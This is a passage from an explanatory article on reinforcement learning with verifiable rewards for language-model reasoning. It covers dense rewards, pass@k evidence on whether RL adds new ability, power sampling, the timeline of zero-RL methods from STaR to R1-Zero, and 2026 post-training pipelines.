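The last row of the table comes from a *dense* reward, which gives credit for partly correct answers. Another language model, with 32 billion parameters, checked for five steps specific to this problem, with more credit for later steps. With this reward, the unaltered model reached 92.2 per cent. For the film line, Clay and colleagues based the dense reward on how many characters the model would have to change to match the target. Qwen3-1.7B reached 48.8 per cent with this reward, compared with 10.0 per cent without it. Qwen2-1.5B reached only 7.0 per cent.

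Clay and colleagues found that dense rewards greatly helped some models that rarely produced the target, but no model with an initial success rate of 0.00 per cent learned to produce it. These results do not fully support their broader conclusion that the need for some initial success comes from all-or-nothing rewards and is not a general limit of reinforcement learning.

The suppressed copy did make progress on the AIME problem. Its average reward rose to about 0.6, the reward for an answer that completes all five steps without getting the right result, or that gives 118 instead of 117 because it counts the pair (0, 0) twice. The copy may have learned most of the solution without ever reaching the correct answer.

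The method also required someone to know the solution to a single problem and write a scoring scheme for it. The team tested the model on its training problem, so the high score doesn't show that the model learned algebra more generally. DeepSeek needed step rewards for large collections of problems and found them too much trouble.

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) found that dense rewards did not help with a graph-search puzzle their base model never solved. Methods that assign credit to individual steps also failed, as did methods that encourage varied answers. Adding easier versions of the puzzle to the training set worked. Very easy versions alone were not enough, but mixing in all the easier versions they had was sufficient, so the researchers did not need to find an ideal difficulty.

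This result covers one kind of puzzle, and the researchers had to write their own versions of the rival methods, which may not have been as good as the originals. Still, the result agrees with Zeng and colleagues' finding that weaker models need easier mathematics problems. A base model may not have to solve the hardest version of a task at first if it can sometimes solve an easier version that teaches the same skill.

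### Random rewards on narrow and broad prompts

Clay and colleagues also gave models random rewards between 0 and 1 to see how the choice of prompts affects the outcome. They tracked *entropy*, a measure of how spread out a model's token probabilities are.

| Model | Training prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 100 mathematics problems | Better on MATH and AMC; entropy stayed low |
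| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 10,000 chatbot conversations | Little gain on MATH, worse on AMC; entropy jumped at the first step |
| OLMo 3 after SFT | 100 mathematics problems | GSM8K fell from 86% to about 32%; other abilities mostly survived |
| OLMo 3 after SFT | 10,000 prompts in mathematics, code and instruction following | All tested abilities collapsed at about step 400 as entropy rose |

They think training on narrow prompts makes a model more likely to give the answers it already gives most often, which helps if those answers are usually right. They also think training on broad prompts rewards many different behaviours and gradually erases what the model has learned.

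This explanation fits Qwen better than OLMo. The OLMo model solved 86 per cent of GSM8K before training, so strengthening its usual answers should have helped or at least done little harm. The narrow and broad sets differed in size and subject, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered. Still, the results show that random rewards can badly damage a model and that their benefit to Qwen depends on the prompts.

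### The case that reinforcement learning adds no ability

Reinforcement learning needs an occasional success to start, but a much stronger claim is that the base model also limits what it can achieve. The best-known evidence for this comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They use pass@k with a large $k$ to measure which problems a model can solve at all. They reasoned that if training had taught a model to solve new problems, it should stay ahead of its base model even when both have many attempts.

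They compared Qwen2.5 and Llama base models with versions that other projects had trained by reinforcement learning, including those from *SimpleRL-Zoo*. The trained models were clearly better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could. The results were similar for coding and for mathematics problems with images, although most of the starting models in those tests had already been post-trained.

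A model with many attempts can reach the right answer by luck, so the researchers read some of the solutions. On GSM8K, the base model solved 25 problems at least once but in fewer than 5 per cent of its attempts, and for 24 of them it had written at least one sound solution. On AIME 2024 there were seven such problems, and it had a sound solution for five of the six that the researchers could judge clearly. Coding tests are even harder to pass by guessing, so passing them is stronger evidence that the base model can solve the problem.

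Yue and colleagues add that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, though they checked this on only two AIME problems. They also compared six reinforcement learning algorithms and found little difference between them. In every case, the trained model's single-attempt score was more than 40 points below its base model's score with 256 attempts. So even if the base model sets a limit, these methods were far from reaching it.

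Distillation gave a different result. Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on R1's solutions outperformed its base model however many attempts each was given. This agrees with DeepSeek's finding that a smaller model can learn from a teacher reasoning that it doesn't discover by trial and error.

In their conference slides, Yue and colleagues report the same pattern for Magistral Medium, a much stronger reasoning model. They suggest that pretraining makes rewards reachable by guiding the model towards plausible text, but also keeps it from exploring very different solutions. They still consider reinforcement learning highly useful, because a model that answers correctly the first time is better than one that needs hundreds of attempts.

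### Why pass@k can fall while a model learns

Training may have taught a model to solve new problems even if its pass@256 fell. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a model can learn to solve some problems while losing the ability to solve others. Once a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, its estimated success rate is 12.5 per cent, and at that rate the chance of failing 256 times in a row is about one in 700 trillion. Further training on that problem can therefore make the model more reliable but can hardly raise pass@256. It can also make the model's answers less varied, so the model may stop finding rare solutions to other problems.

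This argument somewhat overstates the problem, because one success in eight may be luck and the true success rate much lower. But the training results support it. The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH and averaged its scores on two harder tests. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the data, pass@1 rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but a larger number that it had solved became unsolvable.

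The researchers then updated the model only on problems where all eight answers had failed. This raised pass@256 above the base model's score on difficult tests. GRPO would provide no training signal from such groups, because subtracting the group's average reward leaves every answer with an advantage of zero. But Chen, Zheng and colleagues give each wrong answer a reward of −1, and an algorithm that doesn't subtract the average can use that reward to make failed answers less likely. That leaves more probability for other answers, some of which may be right. The need for at least one success per group therefore comes from how GRPO calculates advantages, though failures alone give the model much less guidance.

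*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) explains the losses similarly. On problems near the limit of a model's ability, training can commit the model to a wrong approach before it samples a rare correct one.

### Longer training

Liu and colleagues dispute the idea of a fixed limit in their ProRL project, which trains for longer. According to *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), they argue that prolonged reinforcement learning widens the range of problems a model can solve and keeps the trained model ahead of its starting model. However, their starting model was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. It had already learned long reasoning from a stronger teacher, so its success is weaker evidence about what longer training would do for an ordinary base model. Bansal and colleagues' early checkpoints are closer to ordinary base models, and reinforcement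 learning alone raised their pass@32.

Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, compared ProRL's model with seven others trained from the same distilled model, and did the same for ten trained versions of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The study looked at problems that the starting model had solved at least once but in no more than about 10 per cent of its attempts. The problems that improved were highly consistent across independent runs from the same starting model, but the correlation between the two starting models was only 0.25. The starting model therefore strongly influences which problems reinforcement learning can improve, even when groups use different algorithms.

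Yet the starting success rate correlated only weakly with the size of the improvement (0.19 and 0.29). Among problems a model can solve occasionally, a higher success rate does not reliably lead to a larger gain. Pass@k can show that a model has something to learn from, but it does not measure much of what determines how far the model will improve.

### Combining skills the model already has

Another way to test for new ability is to teach a model two skills separately and see whether reinforcement learning can combine them. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, using functions that change strings of text. One function might reverse a word, and another might repeat its last letter. They first trained a model to predict what each function does by itself, then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems that apply one function to the result of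 another.

The model learned combinations it had not seen before and could handle chains of more than two functions, although it had trained only on pairs. The skill also carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic operations. Training the model to predict text from the same data produced none of these gains, and reinforcement learning on the separate functions alone did not teach the model to combine them either. Yuan and colleagues argue that earlier pass@k comparisons were misleading because they used tasks on which the base model already did well with many attempts, which left little room to see a new skill.

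Other experiments suggest that a model that can solve each part of a task may still not learn the whole task through reinforcement learning. *Select and Improve* (2026) first used supervised training on two-part chains of algebra problems, after which reinforcement learning taught the model to solve chains of three to five parts. Without the two-part examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could solve the individual parts. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, found the same in three small language models. Some could carry out every basic operation reliably but did not improve, because they never produced a complete solution during training. Reinforcement learning became effective after supervised training on a modest number of examples that combined the operations.

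These findings can be reconciled. Yuan and colleagues used only the model's own answers in reinforcement learning, so it must sometimes have combined two functions correctly to earn a reward. The models that failed in the other two studies apparently produced correct answers too rarely or not at all. Reinforcement learning may therefore be able to build a new skill from old ones, but with an all-or-nothing reward, the model must first solve the task at least once.

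Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, offer some of the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can do more than make the base model's existing solutions more likely. They pretrained a model on chains of simple symbol replacements, then rewarded only correct final answers. The trained model solved new problems that the base model rarely solved even with many more attempts. It first became more reliable at single replacements, then learned to combine several into one valid step. Whether this happened depended on how pretraining had organised the basic skills. The setting is artificial, but because they knew exactly what the model had seen in pretraining, it was easier to rule out that it had already seen the strategy.

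### Getting similar gains by sampling alone

If reinforcement learning mainly makes a base model's likely answers more likely, sampling differently from the base model might have much the same effect. Karan and Du (*Reasoning with Sampling*, 2025) tried this without training, a data set or a program to check answers. Their method, *power sampling*, raises the probability of each complete answer to a power $\alpha$ and samples in proportion to the result. With their preferred setting of $\alpha=4$, an answer twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

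This differs from lowering the *temperature*, a common setting that makes a model favour its most probable next token. Suppose a model can write only three answers. One begins with A and has a probability of 44 per cent, and the other two begin with B and have 28 per cent each. Take $\alpha=2$ to keep the arithmetic simple:

- Low temperature squares the probability of each first token. A gets $0.44^2=0.19$ and B gets $0.56^2=0.31$, so it favours B.
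- Power sampling squares the probability of each complete answer. A gets $0.44^2=0.19$ and B gets $0.28^2+0.28^2=0.16$, so it favours A, which leads to the most likely answer.

A program can't calculate these values for every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate them. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. Their program then picks a random point in the answer so far, has the model rewrite everything after it, and uses the base model's probabilities to decide whether to keep the new version. It repeats this process ten times before the model writes the next block.

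On MATH-500, the results were close to those of GRPO for the two Qwen models:

| Model | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |

GRPO had an advantage here because the models had trained with it on similar MATH problems. On HumanEval, a coding test, power sampling did better than GRPO for all three models. Power sampling also kept the answers more varied, so it outperformed GRPO when the models had several attempts.

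For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, sampling at low temperature, without any training, accounts for 19.4 of the 28.9 points gained with GRPO. Much of the apparent benefit of training therefore comes from comparing it with a poor way of sampling from the base model, as in the random-reward experiments. The Phi comparison is weak evidence about base models, because that model had already been through post-training and GRPO barely improved its MATH-500 score. Contamination is also a concern for the Qwen models, since the most likely complete answer to a problem seen in training may be memorised.

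Power sampling generates nearly nine times as many tokens for every question, while reinforcement learning does most of its extra computation once, during training. The experiment is still good evidence that the Qwen base models could already achieve much of the performance they showed after GRPO. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning can only sharpen a model, because two methods can reach similar scores in different ways.

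### What many attempts can and cannot show

If a base model writes a sound solution in one of 256 attempts, reinforcement learning did not have to teach it that solution from scratch. This is the best-supported conclusion from the pass@k studies.

A base model's failures are much harder to interpret than its successes. A model with a 0.1 per cent chance of solving a problem will fail all 256 attempts about 77 per cent of the time. As Qu points out, a limited number of samples cannot distinguish a solution with zero probability from one that is very rare. The base model may therefore already have been able to solve some of the problems that appeared to become solvable in Chen, Zheng and colleagues' experiment.

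Sampling settings also affect which problems a base model can solve. Yue and colleagues used a common method that excludes the least likely tokens at each step, which can make a rare solution impossible to generate. Without such a cut-off, a language model gives every text at least a tiny probability, so it would eventually solve any problem given enough attempts.

A model given many attempts can also reach the right answer by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have about a 64 per cent chance of producing the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts. Guessing is an unlikely explanation for most of Yue and colleagues' results, judging by the solutions they read, but they could check only a small number of problems this way.

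Finally, pass@k hardly reflects reliability. If training raises a model's success rate on a problem from 2 to 90 per cent, pass@256 barely changes, because it was already above 99 per cent. Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition. For training, the more useful measure is what Qu calls *effective* support, which is whether the model succeeds often enough for a run to find those successes within its budget. The model can produce both a solution that appears once in five attempts and one that appears once in 100,000, but the second takes about 20,000 times as many attempts to find.

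## Would the simple methods have worked on earlier base models?

If a simple method needs a base model that succeeds often enough to learn from, it could not have worked before such models existed. Most simple methods came out within months of the base models they used. Researchers may have simplified post-training as soon as they could, but the timing has other possible explanations. Experiments on older models are more informative, and they suggest that rewards for correct answers could teach small models from 2023 to solve grade-school word problems, but not competition mathematics.

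### How soon the methods followed the models

Two projects from before R1-Zero belong in the timeline. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, trained a 6-billion-parameter model called GPT-J on its own correct solutions. Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded Llama 2 models for correct final answers, in some runs with no supervised stage first. The table compares these with the better-known methods:

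| Method | Published | Base model | Model released | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | March 2022 | GPT-J 6B | June 2021 | 9 months |
| LIMA's thousand examples | May 2023 | LLaMA 65B | February 2023 | 3 months |
| URIAL's fixed prompt | December 2023 | Llama 2, Mistral 7B | July and September 2023 | 3 to 5 months |
| GRPO | February 2024 | DeepSeekMath 7B | February 2024 | none |
| Answer rewards without SFT | March 2024 | Llama 2 7B and 13B | July 2023 | 8 months |
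| RLVR in Tülu 3 | November 2024 | Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | 4 months |
| R1-Zero | January 2025 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | December 2024 | 1 month |

The short lags between the release of the base models and the first papers on the methods are weak evidence that the methods needed better models. Researchers usually work with the newest good model they can get. If a method had been feasible two years earlier, the first paper on it would probably still have used a recent model.

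The one-month lag for R1-Zero is also misleading, because DeepSeek developed V3 and R1 at the same time. Its December 2024 report on V3 says an R1-series model wrote reasoning examples for V3's post-training, so some version of R1 existed before V3 came out. R1 in turn used non-reasoning examples from V3's fine-tuning data. *DeepSeek-R1* also reports substantial gains from pure reinforcement learning on an earlier 230-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, apparently DeepSeek-V2 from May 2024. V3 was therefore probably not the first DeepSeek model strong enough for the method. The team gives no dates for these runs, so the real lag could be several months.

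### A simple loop on a model from 2021

STaR is the clearest early example of training on checked answers. Each round has four steps:

1. The model reads a few worked examples and a new question, then writes its reasoning and an answer.
2. A program keeps the reasoning only if the answer is correct.
3. For each question it got wrong, the model sees the correct answer as a hint and tries again to write reasoning that leads to it.
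4. The researchers fine-tune the original base model on all the reasoning they kept, and the resulting model starts the next round.

The loop needs no reward model or human rankings. Zelikman and colleagues show that, without the hints, it approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

The method worked very well on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. GPT-J's accuracy rose from 36.6 to 72.5 per cent, nearly matching the 73.0 per cent of a fine-tuned GPT-3 about 30 times its size. On GSM8K, however, its accuracy rose only from 3.1 to 10.7 per cent. GPT-J could learn only from problems it solved, with or without a hint, and these made up less than 30 per cent of the GSM8K training set.

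The difference between the two tests fits the idea that a model needs some initial success. CommonsenseQA has five choices per question, so guessing gets 20 per cent right. Zelikman and colleagues say the starting model has to do better than chance, and that GPT-2 was too weak to get started even on addition. So models needed a minimum level of ability in 2022, but one from 2021 already had it for some tasks.

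### Rewards for correct answers on models from 2023

Havrilla and colleagues used a method much closer to R1-Zero's, ten months before DeepSeek published it. In the runs without supervised fine-tuning, they showed Llama 2 two worked examples with each question, rewarded correct final answers, and trained with PPO. Single-attempt accuracy on GSM8K rose from 5 to 32 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 3 to 41 per cent for the 13-billion-parameter model.

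Some of this gain probably came from formatting. The larger model started below the smaller one, which suggests that the prompt made its starting score understate its ability. The paper also describes the starting models as both pretrained and instruction-tuned, so they may not have been base models.

More elaborate rewards didn't help. Adding a trained model to judge the answers gave 29 and 38 per cent, slightly worse than checking the final answer alone. Rewards for intermediate steps made little difference.

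But on Llama 2 the simple method did not beat the conventional one. Supervised fine-tuning alone reached 41 per cent with the smaller model and 48 per cent with the larger. By January 2025 the order had reversed on a newer model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Zeng, Huang and colleagues trained on about 8,000 MATH problems. Reinforcement learning alone raised its average on five tests from 30.2 to 48.8 per cent, while supervised fine-tuning on the same problems lowered it to 26.5. This fits the idea that a stronger base model makes the supervised stage less necessary. However, the quality of the supervised solutions may also have differed, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved even with random rewards.

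*SimpleRL-Zoo* itself has the best comparison of models from different dates, because the team used nearly the same recipe on all of them. Here are four of similar size:

| Base model | Released | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after | MATH-500, before | MATH-500, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | September 2023 | 21.2% | 75.0% | 4.2% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | February 2024 | 28.4% | 78.5% | 19.4% | 39.6% |
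| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 39.7% | 79.2% | 13.6% | 23.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | September 2024 | 88.2% | 91.7% | 64.6% | 78.2% |

The newer models finished higher on GSM8K, but they did not gain more. On MATH-500, Mistral gained almost as many points as Qwen. AIME was the only benchmark where the method worked for Qwen and failed for the other three models. A researcher using this recipe in late 2023 would therefore have seen a large improvement on grade-school problems and almost none on competition problems.

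Mistral's answers also got longer, but Zeng and colleagues found that many hit the length limit and turned into incoherent text in several languages. The model rarely checked its work or backtracked at any point in training. DeepSeekMath 7B, only five months newer, learned to check its work more often, and its answers grew from about 300 to over 1,200 tokens. Its pretraining had concentrated on mathematics, so the contents of the training data probably mattered more than the five-month difference in age.

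DeepSeekMath 7B complicates the view that zero RL could not have worked until stronger base models existed. DeepSeek introduced the model in the same paper as GRPO, so by February 2024 the company had both the algorithm and a small base model on which zero RL would later work. But DeepSeek judged its early zero-RL runs mainly by AIME, on which this model barely improved even with the later recipe, so the method could easily have looked like a failure.

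*Progress or Regress?* (July 2024) found a similar split between easy and hard tasks. When models, including Llama 2 7B, were repeatedly trained on their own answers, they improved notably on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA but only modestly on MATH and a coding test.

The most informative experiment would apply a 2025 recipe to a large model from 2023 or earlier, such as LLaMA 65B or Llama 2 70B, but nobody seems to have published one. The old models that researchers have tested are small, so their failures on hard problems could be due to size as much as age.

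In *Lecture 5* of his course on post-training, Lambert says that reinforcement learning for reasoning became viable only with models from about 2024 onwards. That fits the results on competition mathematics, but it is too broad a claim about reasoning in general, since the earlier models Llama 2 and Mistral 7B both improved a great deal on word problems.

### What else had to be in place

R1-Zero differed from Havrilla and colleagues' runs in much more than its base model:

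| Setting | Llama 2 runs without SFT | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7 or 13 billion | 671 billion |
| Answers written in training | about 30,000 for the best GSM8K score | about 5.3 million |
| Answers per question in a batch | 4 | 16 |
| Sampling temperature | 0.2 | 1 |
| KL penalty coefficient | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Room for each answer | at most 4,096 tokens, including the question | 32,768 tokens, later 65,536 |

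A low temperature and a strong penalty both keep a model close to what it already does, so these settings left Llama 2 little chance of developing long reasoning. (PPO and GRPO apply the penalty differently, so the coefficients are only roughly comparable.) Havrilla and colleagues chose them because higher temperatures or a weaker penalty often made training collapse when they started from the pretrained model. The weak base model may therefore have forced them to use settings that limited what it could learn.

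*Long outputs* depended partly on the base model. The original LLaMA could handle only 2,048 tokens at once, a sixteenth of R1-Zero's initial limit for an answer. By July 2024, Llama 3.1 had a context window of up to 128,000 tokens, according to *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025). Developers can extend a model's window after pretraining, so a short window was easier to fix than a lack of mathematical ability.

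Some answer checkers were available from the start, since it is easy to compare a number with the known solution. Checking code was harder. For 7,655 programming problems whose official tests were not public, DeepSeek had an earlier language model write programs that generated new tests. It discarded tests that correct solutions failed and kept those that caught wrong ones. Better models therefore learned from the checkers and also helped build them.

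*Fast sampling* mattered because most of the time in reinforcement learning goes to generating answers. Zelikman and colleagues called text generation a bottleneck in 2022, when generating ten solutions took about ten times as long as generating one. DeepSeek sped it up by using vLLM, a program for generating text efficiently, and by having the model predict several tokens ahead. Generation was still the bottleneck for Olmo 3. Lambert says it took 5 to 14 times as much computation as the training updates, and the processors doing the updates sat idle about 75 per cent of the time.

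A lack of computation probably did not stop the largest companies from trying the simple methods earlier, since the R1-Zero run cost far less than pretraining a leading model. The run would still have been expensive for a university group, particularly without good reason to think it would work.

*Willingness to try* may have been scarcer. Havrilla and colleagues found that the simplest reward worked best, but that the models explored little beyond what they had learned in pretraining. They concluded that progress would require new techniques for richer exploration, such as evolutionary algorithms and prompting methods that search a tree of possible solutions. This was a reasonable reading of their results, but R1-Zero later made progress with essentially the same reward, a much larger model and far more training.

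### The same recipe from several teams at once

*Tülu 3* shows that simple, checked rewards were in use by November 2024, before R1, but as an addition to the usual multi-stage pipeline. Its models went through supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning before PPO training with a fixed reward for each correct answer. The paper presents this last stage as a simplified form of methods like STaR.

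Zeng and colleagues published their Qwen result on 25 January 2025, five days after R1 came out. They say they had completed many of the experiments before R1's release and arrived at a similar recipe independently. They used PPO instead of GRPO. Their model matched the average score of Eurus-2-7B-PRIME, which started from the same base model but also used 230,000 supervised examples and a reward model. Moonshot AI released Kimi k1.5, another reasoning model trained without tree search, on the same day as R1.

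When several teams find the same thing within a week, they are probably responding to something they have in common. That could be better base models or OpenAI's o1, which showed in September 2024 that reinforcement learning could produce strong reasoning and that long answers were worth pursuing. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 that same month, so we can't tell from the dates which mattered more to Zeng and colleagues. DeepSeek and Moonshot both had large models of their own, so o1 is the more obvious influence shared by all three teams.

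DeepSeek's successful run on Qwen2-Math-7B is slight evidence that the simple methods would have worked on earlier base models. Alibaba released that model in August 2024, before o1, so the method could have worked on a public 7-billion-parameter model before anyone outside OpenAI had seen a reasoning model. But there was not yet a convincing reason to run it for 10,000 steps.

### What the timing implies about overlooked ideas

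People sometimes cite the late arrival of these methods as evidence that heavily funded laboratories overlook cheap ideas. That inference depends on when the ideas became workable. A method can't work until both the base model and the tools are good enough, so only the time after that can count as oversight:

$$\text{delay from oversight} \le t_{\text{tried}} - \max(t_{\text{base}},\ t_{\text{tools}})$$

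If the simple methods needed a stronger base model, the right-hand side is small and we can infer little about the laboratories from how late they simplified. The right-hand side is large, and the criticism stronger, if an older model would have been enough. The answer differs between methods.

The public record suggests that researchers could not have overlooked zero RL on competition mathematics for long. The earliest base models on which it is known to have worked date from between May and August 2024, and DeepSeek published in January 2025. Much of the time between must have gone into running the experiments and writing them up. Researchers hardly overlooked the approach for easier problems, since they tried answer-checked training in 2022 and again in early 2024.

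OpenAI may be a different case, because it had strong models long before the public did. It released GPT-4 in March 2023, 18 months before o1. Havrilla and colleagues list GPT-4 at 91 per cent on GSM8K, slightly above the 88.2 per cent at which Qwen2.5 7B started its successful zero-RL run. If GPT-4's base model was as well prepared as Qwen's, zero-RL might have worked at OpenAI a year or more before o1. But GPT-4's 91 per cent was measured after post-training. OpenAI has not published what it tried in those months, and companies have good reason to keep a cheap and effective method to themselves.

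The case that researchers overlooked a workable idea is stronger for small sets of examples. In 2021, Askell and colleagues turned base models into passable assistants by putting 14 example conversations in the prompt. It is quite plausible that training on a thousand carefully chosen examples would have worked on the best models of 2021 or 2022. The InstructGPT paper did not report whether a small, selected set would have done as well as its much larger one. Even if the team never tested this, that may not have been a mistake. Paying contractors was cheap next to pretraining GPT-3, and the full pipeline gave better results than prompting, so OpenAI had little reason to find out how much of the pipeline was unnecessary.

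### Post-training in 2026

Post-training of the leading models did not stay simple. DeepSeek added supervised stages and reward models back for R1, and later pipelines grew further. *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) describes post-training as having grown from a relatively short stage into a massive one that covers many tasks at once. It reports that supervised fine-tuning at this scale can produce non-negligible results even without any pretraining. The superficial alignment hypothesis would not predict that, so it may describe LIMA's thousand examples better than it describes the pipelines of 2026.

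Developers have brought back several of the dropped steps, according to Lambert's survey of recent models. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, from December 2025, went through supervised fine-tuning, RLVR in several environments and RLHF. Many projects had removed the KL penalty for mathematics problems, but developers were bringing it back to stabilise the training of agents on long tasks. Developers also grade some answers by checking whether they are correct and others against written criteria, because much of what they want from a model has no single correct answer.

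The largest addition is *on-policy distillation* from several teachers. Xiaomi used it for MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025, and DeepSeek used a version of it for DeepSeek-V4, which it previewed in April 2026. The procedure has three main steps:

1. The developer trains a separate specialist model for each area, such as mathematics, coding or search.
2. A single student model writes its own answers to questions from all these areas.
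3. At each token of an answer, the relevant specialist gives its own probabilities for what should come next, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them.

The student gets corrections on its own text, including its mistakes, unlike in ordinary distillation. It also gets a signal at every token, whereas RLVR gives one reward for a whole answer. Lambert reports that Xiaomi's student matched its strongest teacher in every area.

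DeepSeek compares the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, although using only the most likely tokens would take less computation. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that the full comparison takes considerable engineering, such as loading each teacher only when needed and storing its internal states to rebuild its predictions later. It suggests that discarding the less likely tokens may do more harm when one student learns from many specialists.

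This pipeline is more complex than InstructGPT's. In 2022 much of the work was collecting human answers and rankings, while in newer pipelines much of it is training specialists and combining them. Checked rewards are still a standard way to train on mathematics and code, so this simplification remains in use as one component of a larger system.

The size of the base model still mattered after post-training improved. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the smaller of its two models, at its highest reasoning effort, beat the previous best open model in code and mathematics. But the smaller model scored well below the larger one on tests of knowledge, which the report attributes to the larger model retaining more from pretraining.

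The longer pipelines are consistent with the claim that strong base models made simpler post-training possible. In his book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Lambert argues that the base model determines most of a finished model's potential, but that bringing it out takes a lot of work. That fits Raghavendra and colleagues' finding that better base models also made larger data sets more worthwhile.
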